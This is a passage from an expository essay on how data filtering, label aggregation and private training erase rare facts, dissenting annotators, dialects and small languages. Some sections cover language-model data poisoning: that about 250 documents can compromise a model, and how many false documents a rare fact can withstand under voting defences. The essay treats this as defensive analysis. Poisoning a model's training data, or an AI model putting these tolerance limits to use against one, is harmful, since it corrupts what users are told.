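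The first claim is that what people are in a position to know depends on their history and social situation. A wheelchair user, for example, is likely to know which of a city's "accessible" entrances are usually locked. The second is that a standpoint takes work to achieve. People develop the relevant concepts and habits of attention by reflecting together on a form of oppression and resisting it, so belonging to the oppressed group is neither enough nor strictly necessary. The third is that these standpoints often put people in a better position to understand certain subjects, such as how an apparently friendly stereotype does harm.

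Jingyi Wu's *Epistemic Advantage on the Margin* (2023) formalises this idea using a network model like Zollman's. In the model, members of a dominant group ignore or discount what a marginalised group reports, while the marginalised group learns from everyone. As a result, the marginalised group tends to reach the truth more reliably. Its members are no better at reasoning, but they have more evidence because they see both groups' results.

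In the model, people who are heard less can end up knowing more than the dominant group, but only if they have access to evidence. If exclusion keeps them out of schools and laboratories, or prevents them from seeing the dominant group's results, they may end up with less evidence instead of more.

Critics also object that if everyone's knowledge depends on their situation, it is unclear from what position anyone could judge one standpoint better than another. They point out that marginalised groups disagree with each other and among themselves, so we cannot always use the theory to identify whom to trust. And they argue that if we decide who has achieved a standpoint by checking who gives the right answers, the claim that a standpoint leads to right answers becomes circular.

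Fazelpour and Fleisher endorse standpoint theory, but they note that a weaker claim supports much the same conclusion. People in different situations have different evidence, and a group that excludes some of them loses their evidence. The weaker claim is easier to defend and is enough to justify asking speakers of a dialect whether a word is insulting.

### Dissent that does harm

All these arguments concern people who are trying to find the truth. They don't apply to the tobacco companies that for decades funded research and publicity to make the dangers of smoking seem uncertain. Even sincere dissent is usually wrong when the scientific consensus is well supported. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that the mechanisms that preserve different approaches can also delay agreement on a successful theory. People may also be slightly less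 likely to believe a finding if they think scientists disagree about it, according to several studies cited in *How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake* (2025).

Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner (2015) tried to identify when dissent does more harm than good, with climate science as their main example. They argue that dissent is harmful if four conditions all hold: the dissenting research violates established standards, wrongly rejecting the accepted view would probably have severe consequences, the dissenters protect producers from risk at the public's expense, and the risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different people. Such dissent can take up scientists' time and make them afraid to state their findings plainly.

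Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that nobody has found a reliable way to identify harmful dissent. Bad motives are hard to prove, and a person with bad motives may still be right. Scientists can disagree in good faith about which standards apply, and judgments about acceptable risk depend partly on values. De Melo-Martín and Intemann worry that a policy of suppressing harmful dissent would also silence legitimate critics and do little to address the public's reasons for distrusting scientists.

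Their objections are persuasive against silencing people, but a developer can use Biddle and Leuschner's conditions for the less drastic step of deciding how much weight to give a study. It is often possible to check whether a study met ordinary research standards, and a study that failed to meet them deserves less weight even if its authors were sincere.

Manufactured dissent is another reason not to restrict communication. Rosenstock and colleagues cite simulations by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which better-connected communities were more successful when some members only wanted to win others over to their view.

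### From scientists to training data

Fazelpour and Fleisher apply many of these arguments to AI. They call it "perspectival homogenization" when some part of a system's development unjustifiably removes or weakens relevant disagreement. A majority vote removes the minority's answer, while an average gives it only a small effect. The problem can also begin earlier, if the developer never recruits anyone who would have disagreed.

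Disagreement can matter even in tasks that have a correct answer, contrary to the common assumption that it matters only in subjective ones. Suppose several people examine an AI system's output for privacy risks. One sees a danger that the others miss, because she knows of another dataset that an attacker could combine with the output. Whether the attack would work is a question of fact, and only she knows the answer, but a majority vote would treat her answer as an error.

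Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend that developers look for participants with relevant experience, for example by working with community organisations, and not assume that a person's demographic group guarantees it. During the task, participants should have some chance to see and answer one another's reasons. Afterwards, developers should document the disagreement as well as the result. Fazelpour and Fleisher also recommend asking people to justify their labels, since this can help developers discover that a lone annotator has better evidence or that ten annotators all relied on the same bad argument.

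This is a philosophical framework, and the paper does not test it on AI systems. Some of its support comes from research on human groups, such as the finding that groups whose members disagree do better on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. That finding is a reason to expect discussion to help annotators, but developers can't use it to estimate how much the extra time would improve accuracy.

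Letting annotators interact can also destroy the independence that makes their votes informative. As the marble example suggests, developers can record each person's label and reasons before any discussion, then record what changes afterwards. This would give them both the independent evidence and whatever the discussion adds.

The case for keeping a minority label in a dataset is stronger than the case for funding an unpopular research programme. Kitcher's problem arises because a team working on method B can't also work on method A, but a dataset can hold both labels. Keeping the minority label doesn't justify training a model on it as if it were true, because most dissenting claims are wrong.

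Zollman's model applies less directly to training on a fixed collection of documents. His clinicians go wrong because their beliefs determine which drug they test next, and a fixed collection involves no such tests. The danger returns if a system's current answers determine which documents its developers collect or which questions they send to experts. The developers could then use the solution that worked for Justin and colleagues, which is to occasionally recheck questions that seem settled. A rate of 0.5% would mean rechecking one item in 200, though the simulation doesn't show that this is the right rate for a dataset.

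Mill's case for hearing false opinions applies well to training AI. A false objection can be useful if it comes with a reply, because a model trained on both has a better chance of learning why the accepted answer is right. How prominently a system should present such dissent to users is a separate question. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest giving competing views equal space if they are equally well justified, but space in proportion to their support if there is a justified consensus.

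Manufactured dissent is a bigger problem for datasets than for science. Creating doubt among scientists usually requires something that looks like research, but anyone can fill websites with false claims, and Souly and colleagues needed only about 250 documents to compromise a model. For minority claims too, a developer therefore needs to count how many separate origins a claim has instead of how many documents repeat it.

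## What happens to rare facts when several sources must agree

Counting separate origins keeps one author from being treated as ten sources. But many true facts have only one or two origins, so a rule that requires more will discard them.

### How many facts survive

Suppose very many people could write about a fact, and each has a small, independent chance of doing so. The number of sources that mention it then follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the average number, λ. An agreement threshold of t keeps the fact if at least t sources mention it, which happens with probability

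1 − e^(−λ) · (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(t − 1)/(t − 1)!).

If source counts follow a Poisson distribution, a fact with two sources on average has no sources with probability e^(−2), or 0.1353. A rule requiring at least one source keeps the fact with probability 1 − 0.1353, or 86%. A rule requiring at least three keeps it with probability 1 − 0.1353 × (1 + 2 + 2), or 32%. Both rules keep a fact with 20 sources on average almost every time.

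| Average number of sources | One-source rule | Two-source rule | Three-source rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 9% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 86% | 59% | 32% |
| 5 | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A developer who checks the filtered data for well-known facts will therefore notice no loss at all.

Stricter rules remove a larger share of facts about subjects that few people write about. When λ is small, a fact's chance of survival is roughly proportional to λ^t. If one region's newspapers publish half as much as another's, an obscure fact from that region is about half as likely to survive a one-source rule, but only about an eighth as likely to survive a three-source rule.

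These figures assume that every fact in a row of the table has the same λ. If λ instead varies exponentially between facts, with an average of two, a one-source rule keeps 67% of the facts and a three-source rule keeps 30%. Matching errors can remove more facts. If a program recognises only 70% of the sources that support a fact, perhaps because the others use a different spelling or language, the three-source rule keeps 17% of the facts instead of 32%.

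### How well models recall rare facts

Even without an agreement rule, models are poor at recalling rare facts. Badhe and colleagues report a study in which open-source models missed about 60% of patients' rare diseases, even though the prompt described the relevant signs. They also describe models that do well on bar exam questions but fabricate answers about local statutes and lower-court procedures. Their survey dates from early 2026, so its figures describe older models. They also note that larger models lose fewer rare facts.

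Some of this loss happens in training. A model can reduce its average error by learning what is typical, so it may predict that a person born in 18th-century France was a peasant instead of learning what that person did. Rare facts can also be lost when the model generates text, because standard methods discard unlikely words to keep the answer coherent, and the correct word for a rare fact is often among them.

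There is also a theoretical reason to expect fabrication. Kalai and Vempala proved in 2024 that a calibrated model must fabricate at a rate roughly no lower than the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data, as *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) explains. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies in that data. If many facts appear only once, many others are probably missing, and the model spreads some probability over guesses about them. Deleting the single-source facts would not help, because they only indicate how much is missing.

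### Why rare cases require memorising

Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that a model needs to memorise some labels to come close to the best possible accuracy, because many kinds of data have a long tail of rare cases. In his informal definition, a model memorises an example's label if it predicts that label after training on the example, but would be unlikely to do so otherwise. On his account, a model that ignores anything it has seen only once and learns general patterns instead would lose accuracy.

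Suppose each of 1,000 rare bird species appears in one out of 10,000 bird photographs, so that together they account for 10% of all bird photographs. A training set of 10,000 photographs will contain, on average, one photograph of each rare species. By the Poisson formula, about 37% of these species will have no photograph, 37% will have one, 18% will have two and 8% will have three or more.

If one photograph is enough to recognise a species, a model that learns from every example can identify 63% of the rare birds in later photographs. A model that ignores any species with fewer than three photographs can identify only 8%. Its accuracy over all photographs is 5.5 percentage points lower, because the almost negligible losses on each species add up.

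Some lone examples are mistakes. The only photograph labelled "marsh warbler" might show a sparrow. According to the 2023 survey *SoK: Memorisation in machine learning*, mislabelled examples and useful examples of rare groups are statistically indistinguishable during training. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorising can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory extends to typical datasets.

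Feldman's argument is about classification, where memorising one example can help a model with others like it. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features. A model can't work out an isolated fact, such as a village bakery's closing day, from general patterns, so it can know the fact only by memorising it.

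### Cleaning labels by agreement

If a developer cannot tell rare examples from mistakes using the training data alone, they need other evidence. Li, Ling and colleagues used such evidence in *CARE*, a 2026 paper on image labels that is unrelated to the method of the same name for combining judges' scores. They used a version of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, in which the most common class had ten times as many photographs as the rarest and half the labels were wrong. They compared several ways of correcting the labels before training.

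| Labels used for training | Labels still wrong | Accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 50% | 79.5% |
| Same correction rule for all classes, first setting | 24% | 79.6% |
| Same correction rule for all classes, second setting | 25% | 76.8% |
| *CARE* | 28% | 80.9% |
| True labels | 0% | 84.8% |

Correcting half of the wrong labels with a uniform rule barely improved the model in one setting and lowered its score by 2.7 points in the other. *CARE* left more labels wrong but produced a better model, because it corrected the rare classes more accurately. A developer who measured only the share of wrong labels would have chosen the worse method.

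*CARE* combines three votes on each photograph, from the existing label, a model that compares the photograph with the class names, and an image classifier. It requires stronger agreement for rare classes than for common ones, because a few photographs of common objects wrongly placed in a rare class could otherwise outnumber the photographs that belong there.

This seems to conflict with the survival calculation, in which strict rules are worst for rare material. But the votes in *CARE* come from models that already encode some information about what the objects look like, so a genuine photograph of a rare object can pass a strict test even if it is the only one. A three-source rule for documents depends only on whether other people happened to write about the same thing.

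### Voting among models that read different documents

A developer can also keep every document and apply the agreement rule to models instead. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed this as a defence against deliberately corrupted data. It works as follows:

1. A hash function, which turns an example's content into a number, assigns each training example to one of k parts.
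2. A separate model trains on each part.
3. All k models vote on each question, and the answer with the most votes wins.

Each document is assigned to a part of the training data based only on its own content. Adding or removing one document therefore changes one part, which affects one model and at most one vote. Each changed vote can cut the winner's lead by two, so adding or removing any 120 documents can't overturn a lead of 240 votes (119 if a tie would go to the runner-up). Editing a document counts as two changes, because the new version may land in a different part.

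How much protection this gives depends on the task. On a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee correct answers for at least half the test images even with more than 500 training images added or removed. On CIFAR-10, a set of more varied photographs, the limit for the same guarantee was nine.

The same guarantee also limits the influence of true documents. Suppose three documents record that the village bakery closes on Tuesdays, and a developer trains 100 models on separate parts of the data. At most three models train on the fact. If the other 97 answer Sunday, because most bakeries close then, Sunday wins by 97 votes to three. The method would certify this wrong answer as safe against 47 changed documents. A single model trained on all the data might have learned the fact from its three mentions.

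The three votes could win if the uninformed models abstained. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) tested a version of this on photographs. A vote counted only if the voter found training examples similar to the new photograph. In the bakery example, Tuesday would then win by three votes to zero. But a lead of three is safe against only one changed document, so abstention would let the rare fact win but give it little protection.

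*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) proposes training several models on each part of the data. This exposes more of the voting models to a rare correct document, but also to a false one.

Using fewer models also helps rare material, because each model sees more of it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) used 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes to study how many models a developer can use without losing accuracy. It found that dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples one model needs gives a good estimate. By the same reasoning, the limit for a rare subject depends on how many examples of that subject there are. If a model needs 20 texts to learn a dialect's spelling and the corpus has 200, only about ten models can learn it, even if the whole corpus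 could support a thousand.

### How many false documents a fact can withstand

Wang and colleagues also proposed a limit on how much corruption any method can tolerate, the **Lethal Dose Conjecture**. It holds that if the most efficient learner needs at least n clean examples to answer a given question reliably, then no method trained on N examples can tolerate more than about N/n corrupted ones, up to a constant factor. The conjecture assumes an attacker who knows how the clean data arise and can both add and remove examples.

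If a task needs 1,000 clean examples and the training set has a million, the set can tolerate at most on the order of 1,000 corrupted examples. At that level, a random draw of 1,000 examples would contain one corrupted example on average, leaving fewer clean examples than the task needs.

Wang and colleagues proved the relationship in three settings:

- **Matching groups to names.** The learner can already sort examples perfectly into k groups, and only has to learn each group's name. It needs on the order of k examples and can tolerate about N/k corrupted ones.
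- **Instance memorisation.** There are m items whose labels have nothing to do with each other. The learner needs on the order of m examples and can tolerate about N/m corrupted ones.
- **Overlapping clouds.** Each class is a round cloud of points with the same spread, known as an isotropic Gaussian. The learner needs more examples, and can tolerate less corruption, when the nearest clouds are harder to tell apart.

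Their paper does not prove the general conjecture. If it is true, Deep Partition Aggregation is close to the best possible defence, provided its models learn as efficiently as possible.

Instance memorisation is the closest match to rare facts. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents about 2,000 unrelated facts, so N/m, the average number of documents about each fact, is five. If five documents say that a train leaves at 8:05, an attacker can add five that say 8:15. The learner then has equal evidence for both times and can only guess. It can therefore tolerate only about as many false documents about a fact as there are true ones, no matter how large the rest of the corpus is. The 250 corrupted documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues would outnumber the true reports of most rare facts.

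Later theorems support the same conclusion for an attacker who knows which question the model will face and can corrupt a share η of the training data. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) report a 2022 result that when some available rule is always right, the lowest achievable error in the worst case is proportional to dη, where d measures how many items can have unrelated labels. They proved that when no rule is perfect, the unavoidable extra error is about √(dη).

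They illustrate this with d coins, each with its own unknown bias. The training data contain N tosses, about N/d of each coin, and the attacker can concentrate all the corruption on the coin that matters. With 100 coins, an attacker who can corrupt 0.5% of all tosses can corrupt half the tosses of any one coin.

Better learning methods can raise the limit for some tasks. Wang and colleagues trained their voting models on altered copies of each image, which roughly doubled the number of corrupted images the models could tolerate on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on traffic signs. But this works because one picture of a stop sign helps a model recognise others, while the rest of the corpus doesn't help a model learn an isolated fact.

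The proof for instance memorisation assumes that the learner has no reason to prefer one label to another, so the learner judges documents only by their content and by how many contain the same claim. Knowing which document came from the railway company would give it such a reason. A developer who wants to protect rare facts from false claims should therefore record where documents come from, since a higher threshold would discard the true fact along with the false claim.

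### Voting for the sake of privacy

**PATE** (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), a version of the teacher-and-student scheme for protecting private records, uses nearly the same kind of vote. Each teacher trains on a separate part of the records, and the teachers then vote on labels for public, unlabelled examples. The system adds random noise to each vote count and reports only the label with the highest noisy count. The student learns from these labels.

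The aim is **differential privacy**, which limits how much anyone can learn from the output about a single record. Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 2, the factor is about 7.4.

The noise does most harm where the vote is close. Tran, Dinh and colleagues (2021), in *A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles*, calculate how often it changes the result when all k teachers agree. With two possible answers, the same reasoning applies to any vote that one answer leads by g votes. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the probability that the losing answer comes out ahead is

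1 − Φ(g / (√2 · σ)),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. In one of their experiments there were 150 teachers and σ was 50. At those settings, noise would overturn a unanimous vote 1.7% of the time, but a vote of 90 to 60 about 34% of the time.

Votes about small groups tend to be close. *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) describes 250 teachers trained to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. About 1% of the people in the data had a PhD, or only one or two per teacher. The teachers agreed less often about PhD holders than about other people, even though the data did not state anyone's education. With so few examples, each teacher learns from different oddities, so their predictions differ.

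The main alternative to PATE is **DP-SGD**, or differentially private stochastic gradient descent. In ordinary training, each example pushes the parameters in the direction that reduces the model's error on it. DP-SGD caps the size of each push and adds random noise to the total. If a thousand documents push the same way, their combined effect stands out from the noise, but the effect of a single document is easily lost.

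PATE seems to harm rare classes less than DP-SGD does. *DP-SGD vs PATE* (Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues, 2021) compared the two methods on handwritten digits, using 500 training images of the digit 8 and 5,000 of every other digit. At the same ε, PATE was about twice as accurate as DP-SGD on the 8s. Uniyal and colleagues suggest this is because DP-SGD adds noise at every update, while PATE's teachers train without noise. On photographs of house numbers, however, both methods were right on fewer than 5% of the 8s, even though 8s were less rare in that dataset, with half as many as each other digit. The models were small, and PATE also needs public examples, which a hospital may not have.

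The number of teachers matters too. Ten gave the best results, while with 250, when each teacher would have had about two images of an 8, accuracy on the handwritten 8s was close to zero. Adding teachers makes the noise less important, as Tran and colleagues' formula implies, but it also gives each teacher less data. A developer who chooses the number by overall accuracy may set it too high for the rare class.

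Better engineering may reduce these losses but probably can't remove them. *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models* (Tran and Fioretto, 2023) cites a proof that no private learning algorithm can be highly accurate for minority groups when the data have a long tail. This fits Feldman's argument, because rare cases require a model to depend on individual examples, and differential privacy restricts that dependence.

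### What private training costs now

*VaultGemma* (2025) gives a more recent measure of what is lost and describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained entirely with DP-SGD, at the time the largest open model of its kind. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The noise added at each update had a standard deviation, in any one direction, of 0.61 times the largest contribution a single sequence could make. The team tested about a million passages from the training data and found none that the model had memorised.

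VaultGemma answers far fewer factual questions correctly than a comparable model trained without privacy protection. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, it scored 11.2%, which is 28% of Gemma 3 1B's 39.8%. Other abilities suffered less. VaultGemma scored 39.1% against 61.0% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, and 51.8% against 71.3% on easy science questions. Guessing would earn about 25% on both of those tests, and VaultGemma's margins above that level were 39% and 58% of Gemma 3's. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because Gemma 3 is a newer design.

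In 2026, Ramesh and colleagues asked VaultGemma and other models to write encyclopedia articles, then measured the percentage of claims in them that the real Wikipedia articles supported.

| Model | Articles on AI | Articles on science | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma (1 billion parameters, private) | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| Gemma 3 (1 billion) | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
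| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion, 2019) | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

Gemma 2 was trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma but is twice the size. On science, VaultGemma did about as well as GPT-2 XL, which came out before anyone had written those articles. A language model checked the claims and often disagreed with human annotators about which ones had support. But in a related test, the annotators also found more unsupported claims from a privately trained model than from an ordinary one.

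Ramesh and colleagues also measured how often a fact must appear before a model learns it. They invented facts about fictional places, such as a country's capital, and trained the small model GPT-2 on them for 15 passes. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. With ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts, even those it had seen 900 times in all.

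These thresholds do not carry over directly to large models. The invented dataset was tiny, so the noise was large compared with the data, whereas VaultGemma processed about 518,000 sequences at each update and learned some facts with an ε of only 2. The direction of the effect is still clear. Private training spread the models' probability over more possible words, which made them more likely to make false statements instead of simply leaving out what they had failed to learn.

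Developers can avoid some of this loss by using private training only for records that need it. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what a model had learned in ordinary pretraining. A model could therefore learn from a published report of a drug's side effect during pretraining, and from patients' notes during private fine-tuning. *VaultGemma* warns that web text can also contain personal information, which private fine-tuning does not protect. Developers would have to remove that information before pretraining while keeping the published report.

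## How filters and merged labels treat dialects, small languages and outvoted annotators

Rare text can disappear long before any private training or voting. Developers usually start from a crawl of the public web and discard most of it, because much of it is spam, repeated menus or pornography. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used English corpus, keeps about 2.1% of the text in its original pool, according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). Nobody can read billions of pages, so programs choose which to keep. They give better scores to text that resembles what many other people have written, so they can have much the same effect as an agreement rule, even though they don't count how many sources support a claim.

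### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier scores each page, and the developer keeps the pages that score well. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. A page scored well if its words were more typical of those sources than of the random pages. The training labels didn't include whether a page was accurate or well written.

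Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this classifier and ran it on 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers. Newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was modest. With other factors held constant, a school in an entirely rural county scored about 7 points lower on a 100-point scale than one in an entirely urban county, and a school in an area with twice the home values scored one point higher. Together, the school and neighbourhood factors explained 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

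Subject matter had larger effects. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. But articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, so the scores did not indicate accuracy.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites whose creators described themselves on an "about" page. With a classifier like GPT-3's, discarding the lowest-scoring tenth of pages removed 33% of those by home inspectors, while keeping only the highest-scoring tenth retained 38% of those by news correspondents. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations generally scored slightly lower. But the filters did not always favour the powerful. They kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, and a country's scores were not significantly related to its gross domestic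 product.

Newer classifiers use an explicit definition of quality. For FineWeb-Edu, a large English corpus, a language model scored sample pages by their usefulness for teaching in schools, and a smaller model learned to imitate those scores. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that this filter kept 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in the parent corpus, FineWeb. The scoring instructions award points for relevance to school curricula and for writing that is easy to follow. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) uses the same instructions for other languages, adding only the name of the language. By this standard, an ordinary conversation in dialect deserves a low score even if it is fluent.

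A filter can accept one page and reject another with the same facts because the first sounds more like an encyclopedia. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing their information. Depending on the classifier, about 5 to 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. Some of this increase may be deserved, since clear writing is one of the criteria.

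### Word blocklists

A blocklist is cruder, because a single listed word is enough to remove a page. The best-known case is C4, an English corpus that Google researchers built from a 2019 web crawl. They filtered it with a list of "bad" words originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined what the list removed, sorting documents by dialect with a program trained on tweets and US census data. The list removed 42% of documents classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as white-aligned English. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% belonged to clusters of mainly sexual content. Other clusters concerned science, medicine, law and politics.

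The 42% figure is less certain than it looks. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American English checked 1,054 texts that the same program had assigned to that dialect. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the program rated 50 to 60% likely to be in it, but in only 23% of those it rated above 90%. Many of the texts without such features were lists of search terms and artists' names, so little is lost by filtering them out.

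However, Deas and colleagues also found evidence that supports the original finding, using a program that looks for grammatical constructions such as "he be driving", which means that he drives habitually. The blocklist lowered the frequency of every construction they measured and changed which ones were most common.

Current corpora contain even less of the dialect. By the first program's count, it makes up about 0.07% of the documents in C4, 0.03% of those in FineWeb and 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, which was selected from FineWeb. The program's mistakes make each figure unreliable, but they are unlikely to explain the thirtyfold difference between the last two. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters and found that most were more likely to keep mainstream English than the dialect, especially when the dialect texts were social media posts or song lyrics.

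Putting the removed pages back would not be enough to represent the dialect well. Song lyrics are not everyday speech, and some of the texts in C4 that looked like African American English came from companies' social media accounts. Deas and colleagues judge that more than a quarter of the dialect texts in C4 may be inappropriate for a model to imitate.

### Language identification

A language identifier guesses which language a page is in, usually from short sequences of letters, and gives the guess a confidence score. The developer sets the minimum score a page needs to be kept. Text scores well if it resembles the identifier's training examples, which for many small languages are nearly all religious.

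Standard tests miss this weakness because they use clean, professionally translated text. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) worked with more than 80 volunteers to label real web text in 109 languages and dialects. They measured identifiers by F1 score, where 100 means finding all the text in a language and nothing else. GlotLID, which covers more than 1,800 languages, averaged 96.5 on a set of professional translations but 68.6 on the web text, counting only languages it covers. Even the lower score may be too high, because the volunteers mostly saw text that existing identifiers had already recognised.

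Even an accurate language identifier can also fill a small language's corpus with text from a larger one. Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 pages in a small language and a million in a similar, larger one. An identifier that labels 99% of each correctly will put 990 pages of the small language in its corpus, along with 10,000 pages from the larger one. About 91% of the small-language corpus is then in the wrong language.

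Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) found contamination on this scale when they built *FineWeb2*, a corpus covering more than 1,000 languages. For each badly affected language, they listed words that are common in it and rare elsewhere, and removed pages with none of those words. This made the corpora for some languages much purer. But the lists were too strict for others, such as English-based pidgins, so the team also kept pages whose web address contained the language's name or code.

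Penedo and colleagues also set a separate confidence threshold for each language, because language identifiers give lower confidence scores to languages with close relatives. For Swahili, a threshold of about 0.3 gave the best results, but it still removed almost 65% of the pages. In the finished corpus, 70% of the 1,868 language-script pairs got more than half their documents from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model trained on such a corpus may learn these languages mainly from scripture and encyclopedia entries and learn hardly any of their everyday speech.

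Language identifiers can also reject text in a large language if it comes from an unexpected place. Lucy and colleagues found that CLD2, an identifier used to select English pages, was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as those associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages contained Asian names that CLD2 misclassified as another language, while others did mix languages or include translations. Asian pages still scored lower after the team accounted for topic and length. *AQL-Lite* (2026) describes an Arabic pipeline in which one rule also removes technical writing and standard Arabic that contains many words in Latin letters.

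### Why developers still need filters

Speakers of small languages would often be worse off without filters. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (Signoroni and Rychlý, 2026) checked corpora of Lombard, which about 3.5 million people speak in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. A native speaker of an Eastern variety read 100 random examples from each corpus. The last column of the table shows how much of the Lombard text used Eastern spelling.

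| Corpus | Usable | Boilerplate | Wrong language or noise | Eastern spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPLT 3.0 (web) | 12% | 1% | 87% | 3% |
| Glot500 (web) | 45% | 23% | 32% | 13% |
| CulturaX (web) | 7% | 93% | 0% | 98% |
| OLDI Seed (curated, paired with English) | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Much of the noise in HPLT 3.0 was text in related languages such as Romansh and Piedmontese. Nearly everything in CulturaX was boilerplate, mostly short Wikipedia entries that a program had written about towns and stations, so its share of Eastern Lombard means little. Careful curation kept OLDI Seed almost free of noise, but the corpus contained no Eastern Lombard. A developer who checked only whether the text was correct Lombard would rate OLDI Seed almost perfect.

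Filters also let through a lot of junk that resembles ordinary text. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) audited the Slovak part of FineWeb2, which has 26.5 million documents. They found 1.4 million machine-generated pages from a single kind of content farm, making up 5.3% of the documents and 12.3% of the words. Most of these pages would also have passed stricter filters.

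Their method is a good way to tell junk from unusual but valid text. An AI agent searched the corpus for suspicious groups of pages and wrote a rule to select each group. A native speaker then judged samples from these groups mixed with random pages, without knowing where each page came from. The speaker found 74% of the content-farm sample defective, compared with 8% of the random pages.

The agent had also flagged a group of pages as machine translations, but the speaker found only one of 14 defective. A developer who trusted the agent would have discarded about 74,000 documents, most of them apparently usable. The speaker confirmed another flagged group, finding 81% of the sampled documents defective. These documents mixed Czech and Slovak, and the labelling rules counted any mixed-language document as defective. Some of them might be worth keeping for a model meant to understand people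 who mix the two languages.

It is less clear how strict a filter should be. Penedo and colleagues found that filtering improved models in all nine languages they used for development. For German, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that repeated training on a small, high-quality selection worked better than a single pass through a larger, less filtered one. But *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found pretraining "surprisingly resilient" to looser filtering. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) recommends using filters to remove bad data, not to select a tiny "golden" subset, which would lack diversity. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) takes this approach to web text, with an extremely low quality threshold that removes only noisy pages.

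The last approach seems safer for dialects. Average test scores are unlikely to show whether it is, because the tests do not measure bias or diversity, as Penedo and colleagues acknowledge. A single cut-off for every language is also a poor choice. *propella-1* (2026) compared six European languages in FineWeb2 and concluded that the same threshold could be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

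### How models treat dialects and small languages

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models text in either African American English or standard American English and asked about the speaker, without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. They were also more likely to convict these speakers and sentence them to death in hypothetical criminal cases. Training on human feedback made the models' open statements about African Americans more favourable but did not remove this hidden bias.

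The newest model in that study was GPT-4, so the results may not hold for current models. They also do not show that filtering caused the bias. A model could learn the same prejudice from stereotyped texts that a filter kept, and adding more such texts could make it worse. Dodge and colleagues argue that removing text by and about minorities from training data will make models perform poorly on such text. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training models with and without the blocklist.

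The gap in ability is clearer for small languages. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to identify the language of short texts. On 76 widely supported languages, it scored 91.8, close to GlotLID's 93.5. On African languages, it scored 66.6 against GlotLID's 90.6. The older GPT-4o scored 57.3 on the African languages, so models were improving, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap further. Naming a language is easier than writing it well, so good results on this test would not show that a model can serve the people who speak it.

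*How AI Fails* (2025) cites several studies in which programs that detect toxic language were more likely to flag African American English. These programs learn from examples that people have labelled, so their errors depend partly on who did the labelling and how the developer combined the labels.

### Five annotators and one remark

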